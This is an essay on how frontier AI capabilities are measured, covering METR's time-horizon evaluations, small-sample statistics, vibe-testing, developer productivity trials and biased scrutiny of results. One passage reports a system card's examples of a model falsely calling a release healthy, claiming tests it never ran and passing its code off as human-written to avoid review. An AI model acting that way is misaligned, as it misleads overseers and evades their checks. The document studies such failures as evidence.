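METR took a more systematic approach to Claude Mythos 5 in June. It wanted a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, so METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. An upper bound requires failures. If a model fails all n tasks, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks is below

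1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 7.6% for 38 tasks and 45% for five. Mythos 5 didn't fail them all. It generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, so METR could not set a bound. METR said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It drew on the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and, in a separate open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. Such mistakes can be a reason to doubt that a model could handle long projects even when its pass rate isn't, though METR didn't report how common they were.

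By September, METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on information from the developer. METR (2026) received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its staff. METR added three tests of its own during ten business days of access:

- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible
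- Sunlight, in which the model does open-ended research and writes a report
- Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test of conceptual reasoning

Mythos 5.1 did much better on the Speedrun than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but it performed below expert level on the two tests that need more judgement. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the models' training for tasks similar to the Speedrun. If so, the model would already have been familiar with this type of task, even if the private restrictions had kept the exact task from it.

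METR considered the high Speedrun result consistent with an above-trend gain in particular research skills, but suspected that these skills weren't enough to automate AI research. The weaker results on the other two tests supported this, as did the impressions of the Anthropic researcher METR had interviewed. A source METR could not disclose also made it more confident about the model's upper limit, so readers can't tell how much of that confidence came from the three tests.

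METR (2026) reported on Mythos 5.2 in November, based on observations from September 23. It called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check. The main evidence was information from Anthropic and, again, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, the task for which METR had recently suspected special training. If that suspicion was right, some of the improvement may be limited to similar optimisation work. METR's conclusion partly allowed for this, since it covered only verifiable tasks, and METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

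### How much five tasks can show

METR (2026) used five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5, another model from the same period. Five tasks can provide real evidence, but less than the usual calculation implies.

Take an imaginary model whose benchmark score suggests that it should solve 80% of tasks of a certain kind. An evaluator gives it five unpublished tasks, and it passes two. If every task has the same chance of success p, the probability of exactly two passes is 10·p²·(1 − p)³:

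true rate of 40%: 10 × 0.16 × 0.216 = 34.6%

true rate of 80%: 10 × 0.64 × 0.008 = 5.1%

The result on these five tasks is 6.75 times as likely if the true rate is 40% as if it is the higher rate. An evaluator who had considered the two rates equally likely should now be 87% confident in the lower one. An evaluator who had trusted the benchmark enough to give 9 to 1 odds on the higher rate should lower their confidence in that rate from 90% to 57%.

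Repeating the same tasks adds less evidence than it seems to. If the model attempts each of the five tasks six times, and each task's outcome is the same every time, it passes 12 of 30 runs. Treating those runs as independent would raise the ratio of 6.75 to the sixth power, or about 95,000. But models usually pass or fail a given task consistently, as METR's data show. If the outcome never varied, the 25 extra runs would add no information about other tasks, and the ratio would remain 6.75.

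Similar tasks cause the same problem. If two of the five tasks need one skill and the other three need another, a model may pass the first group and fail the second. The evaluator has then seen one success and one failure, not two and three:

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.2) = 1.5

In Anthropic's Firefox test, each model made 250 attempts, five from each of 50 starting points. Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs, regardless of the starting point. The 250 attempts therefore provided little more information than a handful would have about how many different bugs the model could exploit.

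The evaluator's choice of tasks can matter even more. Evaluators have good reasons to keep back hard tasks, especially ones that earlier models failed. Suppose the five tasks are hard enough to divide any model's odds of success by 2.67. A model that solves 80% of ordinary tasks then solves 60% of these, and one that solves 40% of ordinary tasks solves 20%:

stronger model: 10 × 0.36 × 0.064 = 23.0%

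weaker model: 10 × 0.04 × 0.512 = 20.5%

Two passes in five are now slightly more likely from the stronger model, so the result that seemed to undermine the benchmark score is instead very weak evidence for it.

| The five tasks | How many times as likely two passes are at 40% as at 80% |
|---|---|
| Unrelated and typical of the benchmark | 6.75 |
| Two skills, each passed or failed as a group | 1.5 |
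| Unrelated but harder than the benchmark | 0.89 |

An evaluator can reduce the problem by choosing the tasks before seeing how the model does on them, and by running a familiar model on the same tasks. Opus 4.6 found two of the five insights in the unpublished machine-learning task, which gave some idea of how hard the task was. Without that comparison, a score of four out of five could have meant either a strong model or an easy task. If the familiar model does much worse than its own benchmark score suggests, the tasks are probably harder than the benchmark, which would also explain the new model's low pass rate.

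METR's December statement about Opus 4.5 gives readers too little detail to make any of these corrections.

### What outsiders cannot check

Keeping tasks secret also keeps outsiders from finding faults in them. Faults are common, and METR's January 2026 revision removed or changed 40% of the original tasks. The public had to wait for METR and its contractors to find the problems in the private tasks. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because anyone can read its problems and tests.

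METR publishes its analysis code and the results of its runs, so outsiders can check some of its analysis without seeing the private tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, for example, could fit different curves to the results. But ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for more data to check whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks.

Outsiders can check even less when the evidence comes from a developer. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Newsroom America, the study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress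 at Anthropic. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reader with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

METR drafted the summaries of its Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 tests, and Anthropic could review and edit them before METR approved the final text. The conclusions may still be right, but readers can't treat METR's tests and Anthropic's benchmark scores as fully independent sources that agree.

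Evaluators could publish tasks once most models solve them, when secrecy has little value left. Outsiders could then look for scoring faults and check how long the tasks take people. This would help least with implausibly high upper bounds, because those depend on the hardest tasks, which evaluators have reason to keep secret the longest.

Publishing a small sample of a suite lets outsiders see what the tasks are like, but the sample may not be representative. METR's public tasks include all of RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 was exceptionally strong. The model would have looked more capable on the public tasks alone than on the whole suite, and much more capable than on the private tasks alone.

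## Hands-on use as evidence

Scored tasks, public or unpublished, usually have clear instructions and a definite end, while ordinary use often has neither. People make vague requests, change their minds halfway through a long conversation and expect the model to work out what they left unsaid. Using a model can therefore expose weaknesses that a task suite does not test, but the user's conclusions may depend as much on the user as on the model.

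### What use covers and what it leaves out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists examples of Mythos 5 falling short of a human researcher. The model reported a production release as healthy without checking it properly. It said it had tested some work end to end when it hadn't. It also tried to claim that its code came from a human, to avoid a second review. Few evaluators would think to write a task for that before seeing it happen.

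Heavy use also reveals rare failures. Suppose a model does something strange in one conversation out of 1,000. Six runs of each of METR's 228 tasks would show the behavior about once, if the tasks gave the model the opportunity. If a company's staff held 10,000 conversations with the model in a day, they would encounter about ten cases.

The company would have to count the conversations to know how often this happens. Anthropic's five examples show that Mythos 5 can behave this way, but without a total, they don't show whether it does so once a day or once a month.

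An individual user has further problems in judging a new model. Users usually try it on their current work, which may be easier or harder than the work they gave the old model. They rarely write down the results, so they remember the striking ones. If a type of failure occurs in 2% of conversations, a user who has ten conversations has only an 18% chance of seeing it. Most users have also already read the model's benchmark scores or other people's complaints about it.

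### How people vibe-test models

Users call this kind of informal evaluation "vibe-testing". To study it in *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers and collected 40 public model comparisons from blogs, forums, news articles and video reviews. Of the volunteers, 82% had vibe-tested a model, mostly with tasks from their own work or by comparing two models' answers side by side. When asked how they judged answers, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fitted their way of working.

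In the same survey, 86% said they had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. This shows the experience is common among people who use AI a lot, since 92% of the respondents used it daily and nearly half were AI experts. The finding doesn't show that the scores were wrong, because many respondents were judging qualities the benchmarks weren't meant to measure.

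Itzhak and colleagues define vibe-testing as evaluating models by interacting with them, where people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answers. To automate this, they had a language model turn a short description of a user, such as a beginner learning Python, into a profile and rewrite benchmark problems to suit that user. Other language models then compared two models' answers from the user's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won automatically.

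Rewriting the problems often changed the winner. When the imagined user was a beginner, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, on the original problems and 77% on problems rewritten for the beginner. With a neutral paraphrase, it won 6%, so rewording alone did not cause the change. For an advanced developer, the rewriting cut GPT-5.1's share of wins from 91% to 58%.

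Part of the reason was style. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions unless the request called for more, while GPT-OSS-20B explained things at length. A beginner who pasted in a bare benchmark problem could conclude that GPT-5.1, the larger model, was worse, then change their mind after mentioning that they were new to Python.

The evidence is weaker for people than for the language models that stood in for them. Six graduate students agreed with the automated judges 89% of the time on the original problems, but agreement was low on the rewritten ones, and the researchers call that part inconclusive. The experiment is still a reason to be careful with reports that one model "feels" better than another. Such reports should at least include what the person asked the models.

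### Generalising from a few answers

A user sees a model do a few things and guesses what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make that guess. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these revisions, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

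For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations for the other, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs where it did. They trained a small language model on the results to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A failure on an easy question was especially likely to lower people's expectations for a hard one, while a success made little difference.

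Language models can fail at easy tasks and still succeed at harder ones. In the study, Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. Failure at an easy task is better evidence about a person's ability, since someone who can't add probably can't do calculus.

The researchers also scored how well people's expectations matched what eight models could do:

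weighted accuracy = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the person's belief that the model will answer correctly, y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the weight on the model's mistakes. The researchers divided the result by its maximum so it lay between 0 and 1. A person with this weighting should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

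People's expectations fitted GPT-4 best of the eight models at the 50% threshold (a score of 0.569) and worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The differences at 99% are small, since the best model scored 0.392, and this part of the study used the small model's predictions of people's beliefs. The models are also very old by now, so the result about how people generalise may have held up better than the ranking.

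Other research is consistent with this. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, a 2023 study, found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is also hard for a language model.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people's opinions of an AI carry over from one task to the next. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a fixed accuracy for each task. Participants whose opinion of the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an opinion 3 to 4 points higher, although the tasks had little in common. Within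 a task, people revised their opinions in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' theorem prescribes.

Slow revision gives a published score a long influence. Suppose two people try the same model. One has read that it succeeds 90% of the time, and the other has heard 50%. Each treats that figure as if it came from ten attempts of their own, and each then sees the model succeed six times out of ten:

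| | Expected beforehand | After full revision | After half the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Second user | 50% | 55% | 52.5% |

After the same experience, their opinions still differ by 30 points instead of 20. If both post their impressions, a reader may treat the posts as two independent pieces of evidence, though they mostly repeat what each person had heard beforehand.

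None of these experiments used professional evaluators, who know that models have uneven abilities and who often spend days using one model. These evaluators may generalise better, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The best-known comparison of impressions with measurement is a METR trial of experienced programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for that task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

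change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The final estimate also adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were even further off, predicting savings of 38% to 39%.

The developers' estimates of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they couldn't tell how AI had changed the time a task took, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. Becker and colleagues also note that some developers found working with AI less effortful, and it is easy to mistake less effort for less time.

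The result is limited evidence about hands-on judgement. To judge their own speed, the developers also had to estimate how quickly they could have done the work themselves, which is harder than watching a model attempt a task and seeing that it failed. The trial was also small, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, and it covered people working on large projects they knew very well. But it does show that even experts in the work can keep a mistaken impression after many hours of use.

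METR started a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

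A study that leaves out such tasks can miss most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and two 20-hour tasks that it cuts to two hours each. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the study, the measured saving is zero.

So the second study doesn't settle whether developers still overestimate AI. Their impressions determined which tasks entered the study, and METR relied partly on conversations with them to conclude that AI speeds them up more now than in early 2025. A reader who re-analysed the data found a speed-up of about 12% on tasks where developers expected to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. The developers may therefore have had some idea of where AI helped most, even if they were far off about how much it helped.

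### Two doubts from spring 2025

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and announced that its Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Users who tried the public version found it much weaker than they would expect from a second-place model, and some suspected that Meta had trained it on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied this. He said the quality was uneven because companies hosting the model were still getting their software to work properly with it.

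The version in second place turned out to be an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. When LMArena tested the public version, it came 32nd. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. The users were right that the score didn't apply to the model they were using, but the evidence doesn't establish the cause many of them suspected.

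LMArena bases its ranking on many thousands of hands-on impressions from people who didn't know which model they were judging. This removes the influence of reputation, but the ranking still measures what people like after a short look. A developer can tune a model for that, much as it can for a benchmark.

The founder of a start-up that uses AI to find security holes in software wrote in spring 2025 that recent models had brought almost no improvement. He said that switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 had clearly helped, both on the company's internal tests and in the quality of its reports. The next two versions of Claude Sonnet brought small gains, and no other new model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference. Founders in other industries had told him much the same.

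This was better evidence than a typical complaint, because the company had private tests and had used them on one model after another. The founder considered three explanations:

- Developers were cheating on benchmarks
- Benchmarks resembled exams and missed the difficult parts of real work
- Models were clever enough, but training had taught them to sound clever, so they reported harmless code as a possible danger

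Replies to the post gave reasons to doubt that cheating explained everything. A search company had tested models on its own unpublished questions and found that they ranked much as they did on public benchmarks and were still improving. A Google DeepMind employee described precautions against contamination, but thought that developers probably overfit to well-known benchmarks. The second explanation looks stronger in hindsight, because METR's first trial used some of the same Claude models and found that they slowed developers down, even though the models did well on coding benchmarks.

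The founder's doubt has held up fairly well as a judgement of that product in those months, but not as a forecast. Claude Mythos Preview later completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, and by June 2026 Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of exploit development. Those tests don't measure whether a model can ignore harmless code in a large company's software, which was the founder's main complaint, but it would be difficult to argue that progress in security had stalled.

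### When a strong model looks weak

Another security tester who replied to the founder had seen the same lack of progress, but couldn't tell whether OpenAI's reasoning models were weak or his team was prompting them badly. The team had not yet adapted its prompts to those models. It had, however, found a way to stop models from reporting imaginary flaws. It required them to supply an input that triggered each flaw, then used software to check that the program reached the relevant line of code. This requirement makes a model more useful, so someone who tested the model without it would underrate the model.

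This is a failure of elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. Casual users often try one prompt, give the model no way to check its work and stop after the first bad answer. In METR's first trial, only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and the group generally had the models produce little text compared with a careful evaluation. Becker and colleagues think better prompting or tooling might have sped the developers up, though those with previous Cursor experience were slowed down about as much as the others.

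The effect on an impression can be large. On the success curve METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.5, which has a slope of 0.585, dividing the odds of success on every task by k has the same effect as dividing the time horizon by k^(1/0.585). To make a model with a 20.4-hour horizon look like one with a 4.8-hour horizon, it's enough to divide its odds by

(20.4/4.8)^0.585 ≈ 2.3

On five-hour tasks, its success rate would fall from 70% to 49%. If METR's staff had used Opus 4.5 with prompts that much worse than those in the formal evaluation, they could have mistaken a 20-hour model for a five-hour one. This probably didn't happen, because they are far better at elicitation than most users, but the reliability of a hands-on impression still depends on the setup.

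Even expert setups can leave much of a model's ability unused. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up on Anthropic's kernel task with one experimental scaffold. Anthropic had set its threshold for the task at 100-fold, and associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. Donahue cites a lower speed-up, 399-fold, for the later and stronger Mythos Preview on what appears to be the same task. The change of scaffold may therefore have mattered more on this task than a new model.

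In hands-on use, a success is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a failure is of what it can't. If a model does a difficult job without help, and the answer wasn't available to copy, it can do that job. If it fails, the user has learned only that it fails with that prompt and those tools. The failure becomes stronger evidence when several people have tried hard to get a better result.

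### High scores and absurd mistakes

People often doubt a model's scores after seeing it fail at something trivial. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around such failures in *Humanity's First Exam*. They started with widely shared posts on X and Reddit showing new models making elementary mistakes, and wrote new questions of the same kinds. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question had to be simple, easy for people without special knowledge, and shocking for a leading model to get wrong.

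The final benchmark has 544 questions in families of four similar ones. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants of the same question, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Yet given four tries, they succeeded at least once on every family, so they could generally solve the questions but didn't do so every time.

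A success rate of 97% still produces plenty of failures. Someone who asks 20 such questions a day will see about four wrong answers in a week, and has only a 1.4% chance of seeing none:

0.97^140 ≈ 0.014

That user may well decide that a score of 97% can't be right, when it is exactly what their week should have looked like.

The failure rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one of five earlier models had made a mistake in four tries. If the true rate is a tenth as high, the user has a 34% chance of seeing a failure in a week. But a million people asking one question each would still see about 3,000 failures in total, and the most ridiculous ones would spread online. People who follow such posts see many failures and almost none of the correct answers.

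Some visible failures do point to a missing ability. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder test of vision, found that the models it compared counted objects correctly only 4.6% to 27.5% of the time. In an earlier round of testing, every model got the same 61.8% of the counting questions wrong, which is unlikely to be explained by bad luck on a single attempt.

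When a model gets a question wrong, a user can often find out whether it is unreliable or unable to do the task by asking again. If it gives the right answer on three of the next four tries, it is unreliable. If it fails every time, even when the question is reworded, it probably can't do the task. Neither result is much evidence about its coding scores, although the studies of how people generalise suggest that many users will lower their opinion of those too.

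### Asking staff in a structured way

Evaluators can collect impressions more systematically by asking many users the same questions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends regular surveys of researchers at AI companies, with questions such as how many hours a week AI saves them and how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. It names low response rates and survey fatigue as the main difficulties. METR's first trial suggests a more serious problem, which is that developers can report that AI saves them time when it actually slows them down.

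In November 2025, Anthropic asked 18 of its staff, mostly heavy users of its coding tool, whether Claude Opus 4.5 could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. None thought so, though half said the model had at least doubled their productivity. The answers about automation were probably more reliable than the productivity figures, because people who work with a model every day see which parts of a junior colleague's job it can't do, but have to estimate how long their own work would have taken without it.

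By February 2026, the survey had become much more important. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company based its judgement of the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The company concluded that it could not.

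The answers were less clear than that conclusion. Five of the 16 respondents at first rated the model at or above the threshold, but some of their other answers didn't fit that rating, such as doubts that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR assumed in its review that Anthropic would correct its report to say that one respondent had never directly put the chance below 50%.

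Following up with people whose answers contradict each other is reasonable. But these people were answering their employer about a model it wanted to release, and a follow-up question can suggest which answer the employer hopes for. It would have been better to have someone outside the company ask all 16 the same follow-up questions, and to publish their answers from before and after the follow-up.

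Sixteen people is also a small sample. If all 16 had clearly said no, and Anthropic had picked them at random, it could be 95% confident that fewer than

1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%

of its staff disagreed. That figure concerns how many people hold an opinion. It doesn't say how likely the opinion is to be correct, and colleagues who use the same tools and talk to each other every day may all be wrong for the same reason.

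In the June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 well below the level of the company's engineers and published examples of the model's shortcomings, along with measures of progress and METR's outside testing. Readers can examine the incidents described more closely than they can a vote, though Anthropic chose which ones to include.

Companies can avoid relying on opinions by recording which jobs their models finish. Naam found that figures from work inside OpenAI and Google were far shorter than benchmark-based horizons, and those figures are closer to this kind of record. Such records have real tasks and a count of failures, which impressions lack. But employees decide what to hand over. If they keep back jobs they expect a model to fail, its success rate will look too high. If they never try the longest jobs, the figures will show what people trusted the model with rather than the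 most it could have done.

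## The risk of doubting only high results

Tasks outside the benchmark suite and hands-on use can show that a score is too low as well as too high. But evaluators mostly rely on them when a result looks too good. If they check only those results, their recorded scores will be too low overall, even if every correction is right, because the scores that are too low go uncorrected.

Suppose an evaluator publishes many results, of which 60% are accurate, 20% are 20% too high and 20% are 20% too low. The errors cancel, so the average is right. The evaluator then finds and fixes every high error but none of the low ones:

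average error = 0.2 × (−20%) = −4%

Only one result in five is now wrong instead of two, so someone who needs the figure for a single model is better off. Someone who averages the results, or compares them with another evaluator's, is worse off. More generally, if the evaluator catches a share c_high of the high errors and a share c_low of the low ones, then

average error = 4% × (c_low − c_high)

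| High errors caught | Low errors caught | Average error | Average size of error, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 8% |
| All | None | −4% | 4% |
| 80% | 50% | −1.2% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 4% |

An evaluator who catches half of each leaves as many errors as one who catches all the high ones, but doesn't bias the average.

Checking high results more strictly is easier to defend if most errors make results too high. If 30% of results are 20 points too high and 10% are 20 points too low, the average is 4 points too high, and correcting only the results that are too high leaves it 2 points too low. But the evaluator has to check both high and low results to learn how the errors are split.

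### Why people check unwelcome results harder

Psychologists call the tendency disconfirmation bias. In Edwards and Smith's *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), people judged arguments on disputed issues such as the death penalty. They spent longer on arguments that contradicted their existing beliefs, thought of more objections to them and rated them weaker.

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Ditto and Lopez gave people a fake saliva test for an enzyme deficiency, using a strip of ordinary paper that never changed colour. Participants who believed that an unchanged strip meant bad news took longer to accept the result, and were more likely to retest themselves, than those who believed it meant good news. An evaluator who reruns a suspicious score but accepts an expected one does much the same.

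Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with oil drops and got a value slightly too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In a 1974 speech, *Cargo Cult Science*, Richard Feynman said that later values rose only gradually because physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, while those who got one close to his didn't look so hard.

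Feynman gave no figures, but there are figures for the speed of light. Four measurements between 1928 and 1941 gave 299,778, 299,774, 299,768 and 299,776 kilometres per second. They differ by at most 10, yet all are 14 to 24 below the true value of 299,792. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 with a stated error of 4, when the real error was about 16. Albert Michelson's 1926 result, 299,796, had been much closer.

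Unequal scrutiny may not be the whole explanation, because three of the four measurements used the same kind of electro-optical shutter and could have shared a fault. But Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, found that physicists had consistently understated their errors.

Later measurements of the electron's charge eventually reached the true value because the charge is constant, but the ability of the best AI model keeps growing, so an evaluator who relies on expectations may never catch up. Suppose ability doubles between evaluations, but the evaluator expects it to grow by only 50%. Each time, the evaluator publishes the geometric mean of the measured value and the expected value, which is 1.5 times the last published result. The first four published results are 13%, 19%, 22% and 24% too low, and the gap settles at 25%. From then on, the published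 results double each time, as the true values do, so the error can't be seen from the growth rate.

### METR's publication policy

Evaluators can also bias a record by choosing which results to publish. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind". A May 2026 version of its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published time horizon. METR says it has limited capacity, may skip releases and prioritizes evaluations that people use to assess risks from autonomous AI. It warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

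Quality control is a good reason to wait before publishing a result. METR's runs should take about a day, but the infrastructure often breaks or a task turns out to need repair. A figure published that day could be too low because the model ran out of tokens, or too high because nobody had yet caught it cheating.

Evaluators may find it easier to stand behind an estimate that looks plausible. METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. Suppose errors of that size are the only reason results differ from expectations, and an evaluator holds back every result more than 42% above what it expected. It would hold back about one result in six, and the results it published would be about 10% too low on average, even if each came from careful, honest work.

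METR's page doesn't give a reason for each missing model, but nothing suggests that METR withheld these three because their scores were high. Its record suggests that it didn't, since it published results for GPT-5.6 Sol even though it considered none of the three figures robust, and it published "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR could remove the remaining doubt by listing every evaluation it starts, with the date and, if it abandons one, the reason. Clinical trial registries work in a similar way.

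### How METR found its regularization mistake

METR's correction of March 3, 2026 may be an example of unequal scrutiny, but METR didn't explain in its account how the mistake was found. The correction lowered the figures for the strongest models, and it came 11 days after METR had published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 with an upper bound of 98 hours. That absurd upper bound may have prompted someone to look for a mistake. But METR had also just changed its suite and its software, and its analysis code is public, so the mistake could have been found through routine work or by an outside reader.

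The correction lowered some results and raised others. METR explains that the mistake had tended to reduce the 50% horizons of weak models and the 80% horizons of all models. For older models, it affected the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon, so someone looking for results that were too low could have found the mistake in those 80% horizons.

METR's next checks were less balanced. After finding one mistake, METR looked for other choices that might distort its results, and most of the alternatives it tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. One alternative, capping task lengths at eight hours, could hardly have raised them, since it only shortens tasks. METR also listed some reasonable changes that it left out because they would have required too much rebuilding for that analysis. One was accounting for people who failed to complete a task, which ErnestScribbler did eight months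 later, raising the horizons. Readers in March therefore saw several reasons to lower the Opus 4.6 estimate but no figure for the main reason to raise it.

METR does look for causes of low scores. Before a full evaluation, its staff fix spurious failures on the development tasks. Its progress report for February 2026 lists both the modelling correction and research on how different scaffolds affect time horizons. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's scaffolds make models look weaker than they are, but acknowledges that METR tested this and found no significant difference.

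The same post also questions the chart for showing too little progress. It calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet obviously more capable than GPT-4, though METR's intervals for the two overlap substantially. METR made the same kind of judgement about Opus 4.5, but in the other direction. But overlapping intervals don't mean that METR found the models equal, so the author's judgement and the chart can both be right.

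### Whether surprising results are usually wrong

Twyman's law, the rule that striking figures are usually wrong, depends on how good people's expectations are. Suppose that 10% of benchmark results are wrong and that every wrong result is surprising. If evaluators have well-calibrated 95% ranges, only 5% of the correct results will surprise them:

probability that a surprising result is wrong = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

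If their ranges are so narrow that 40% of correct results fall outside, the probability is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 22%

The benchmark is equally reliable in both cases, but surprising results are usually wrong in the first and usually right in the second.

Forecasters' record on AI benchmarks is closer to the second case. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), he compared them with the outcomes. The forecasters had expected 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. They also underestimated scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (57.1% forecast, 67.5% actual), but overestimated the robustness of image classifiers to deliberately misleading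 inputs (70.4% forecast, 66.6% actual).

A larger comparison had a similar outcome. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about future risks and technology, including four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions. About half were experts and half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. When the institute checked the answers in 2025, the superforecasters had given the actual AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

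Forecasts of time horizons have missed in both directions. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at a scenario of very fast progress that he had found reasonably compelling, in which the best horizon might have reached eight hours by then. GPT-5, which had just come out, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress had sped up, with the doubling time falling from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, but without the very large jumps the scenario needed.

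Then people began to guess too low. When one forecaster asked his Twitter followers to predict Opus 4.6's time horizon before METR had measured it, their average guess was 7.9 hours, and they expected OpenAI to keep its lead. METR's corrected estimate was 12 hours, the longest on its chart.

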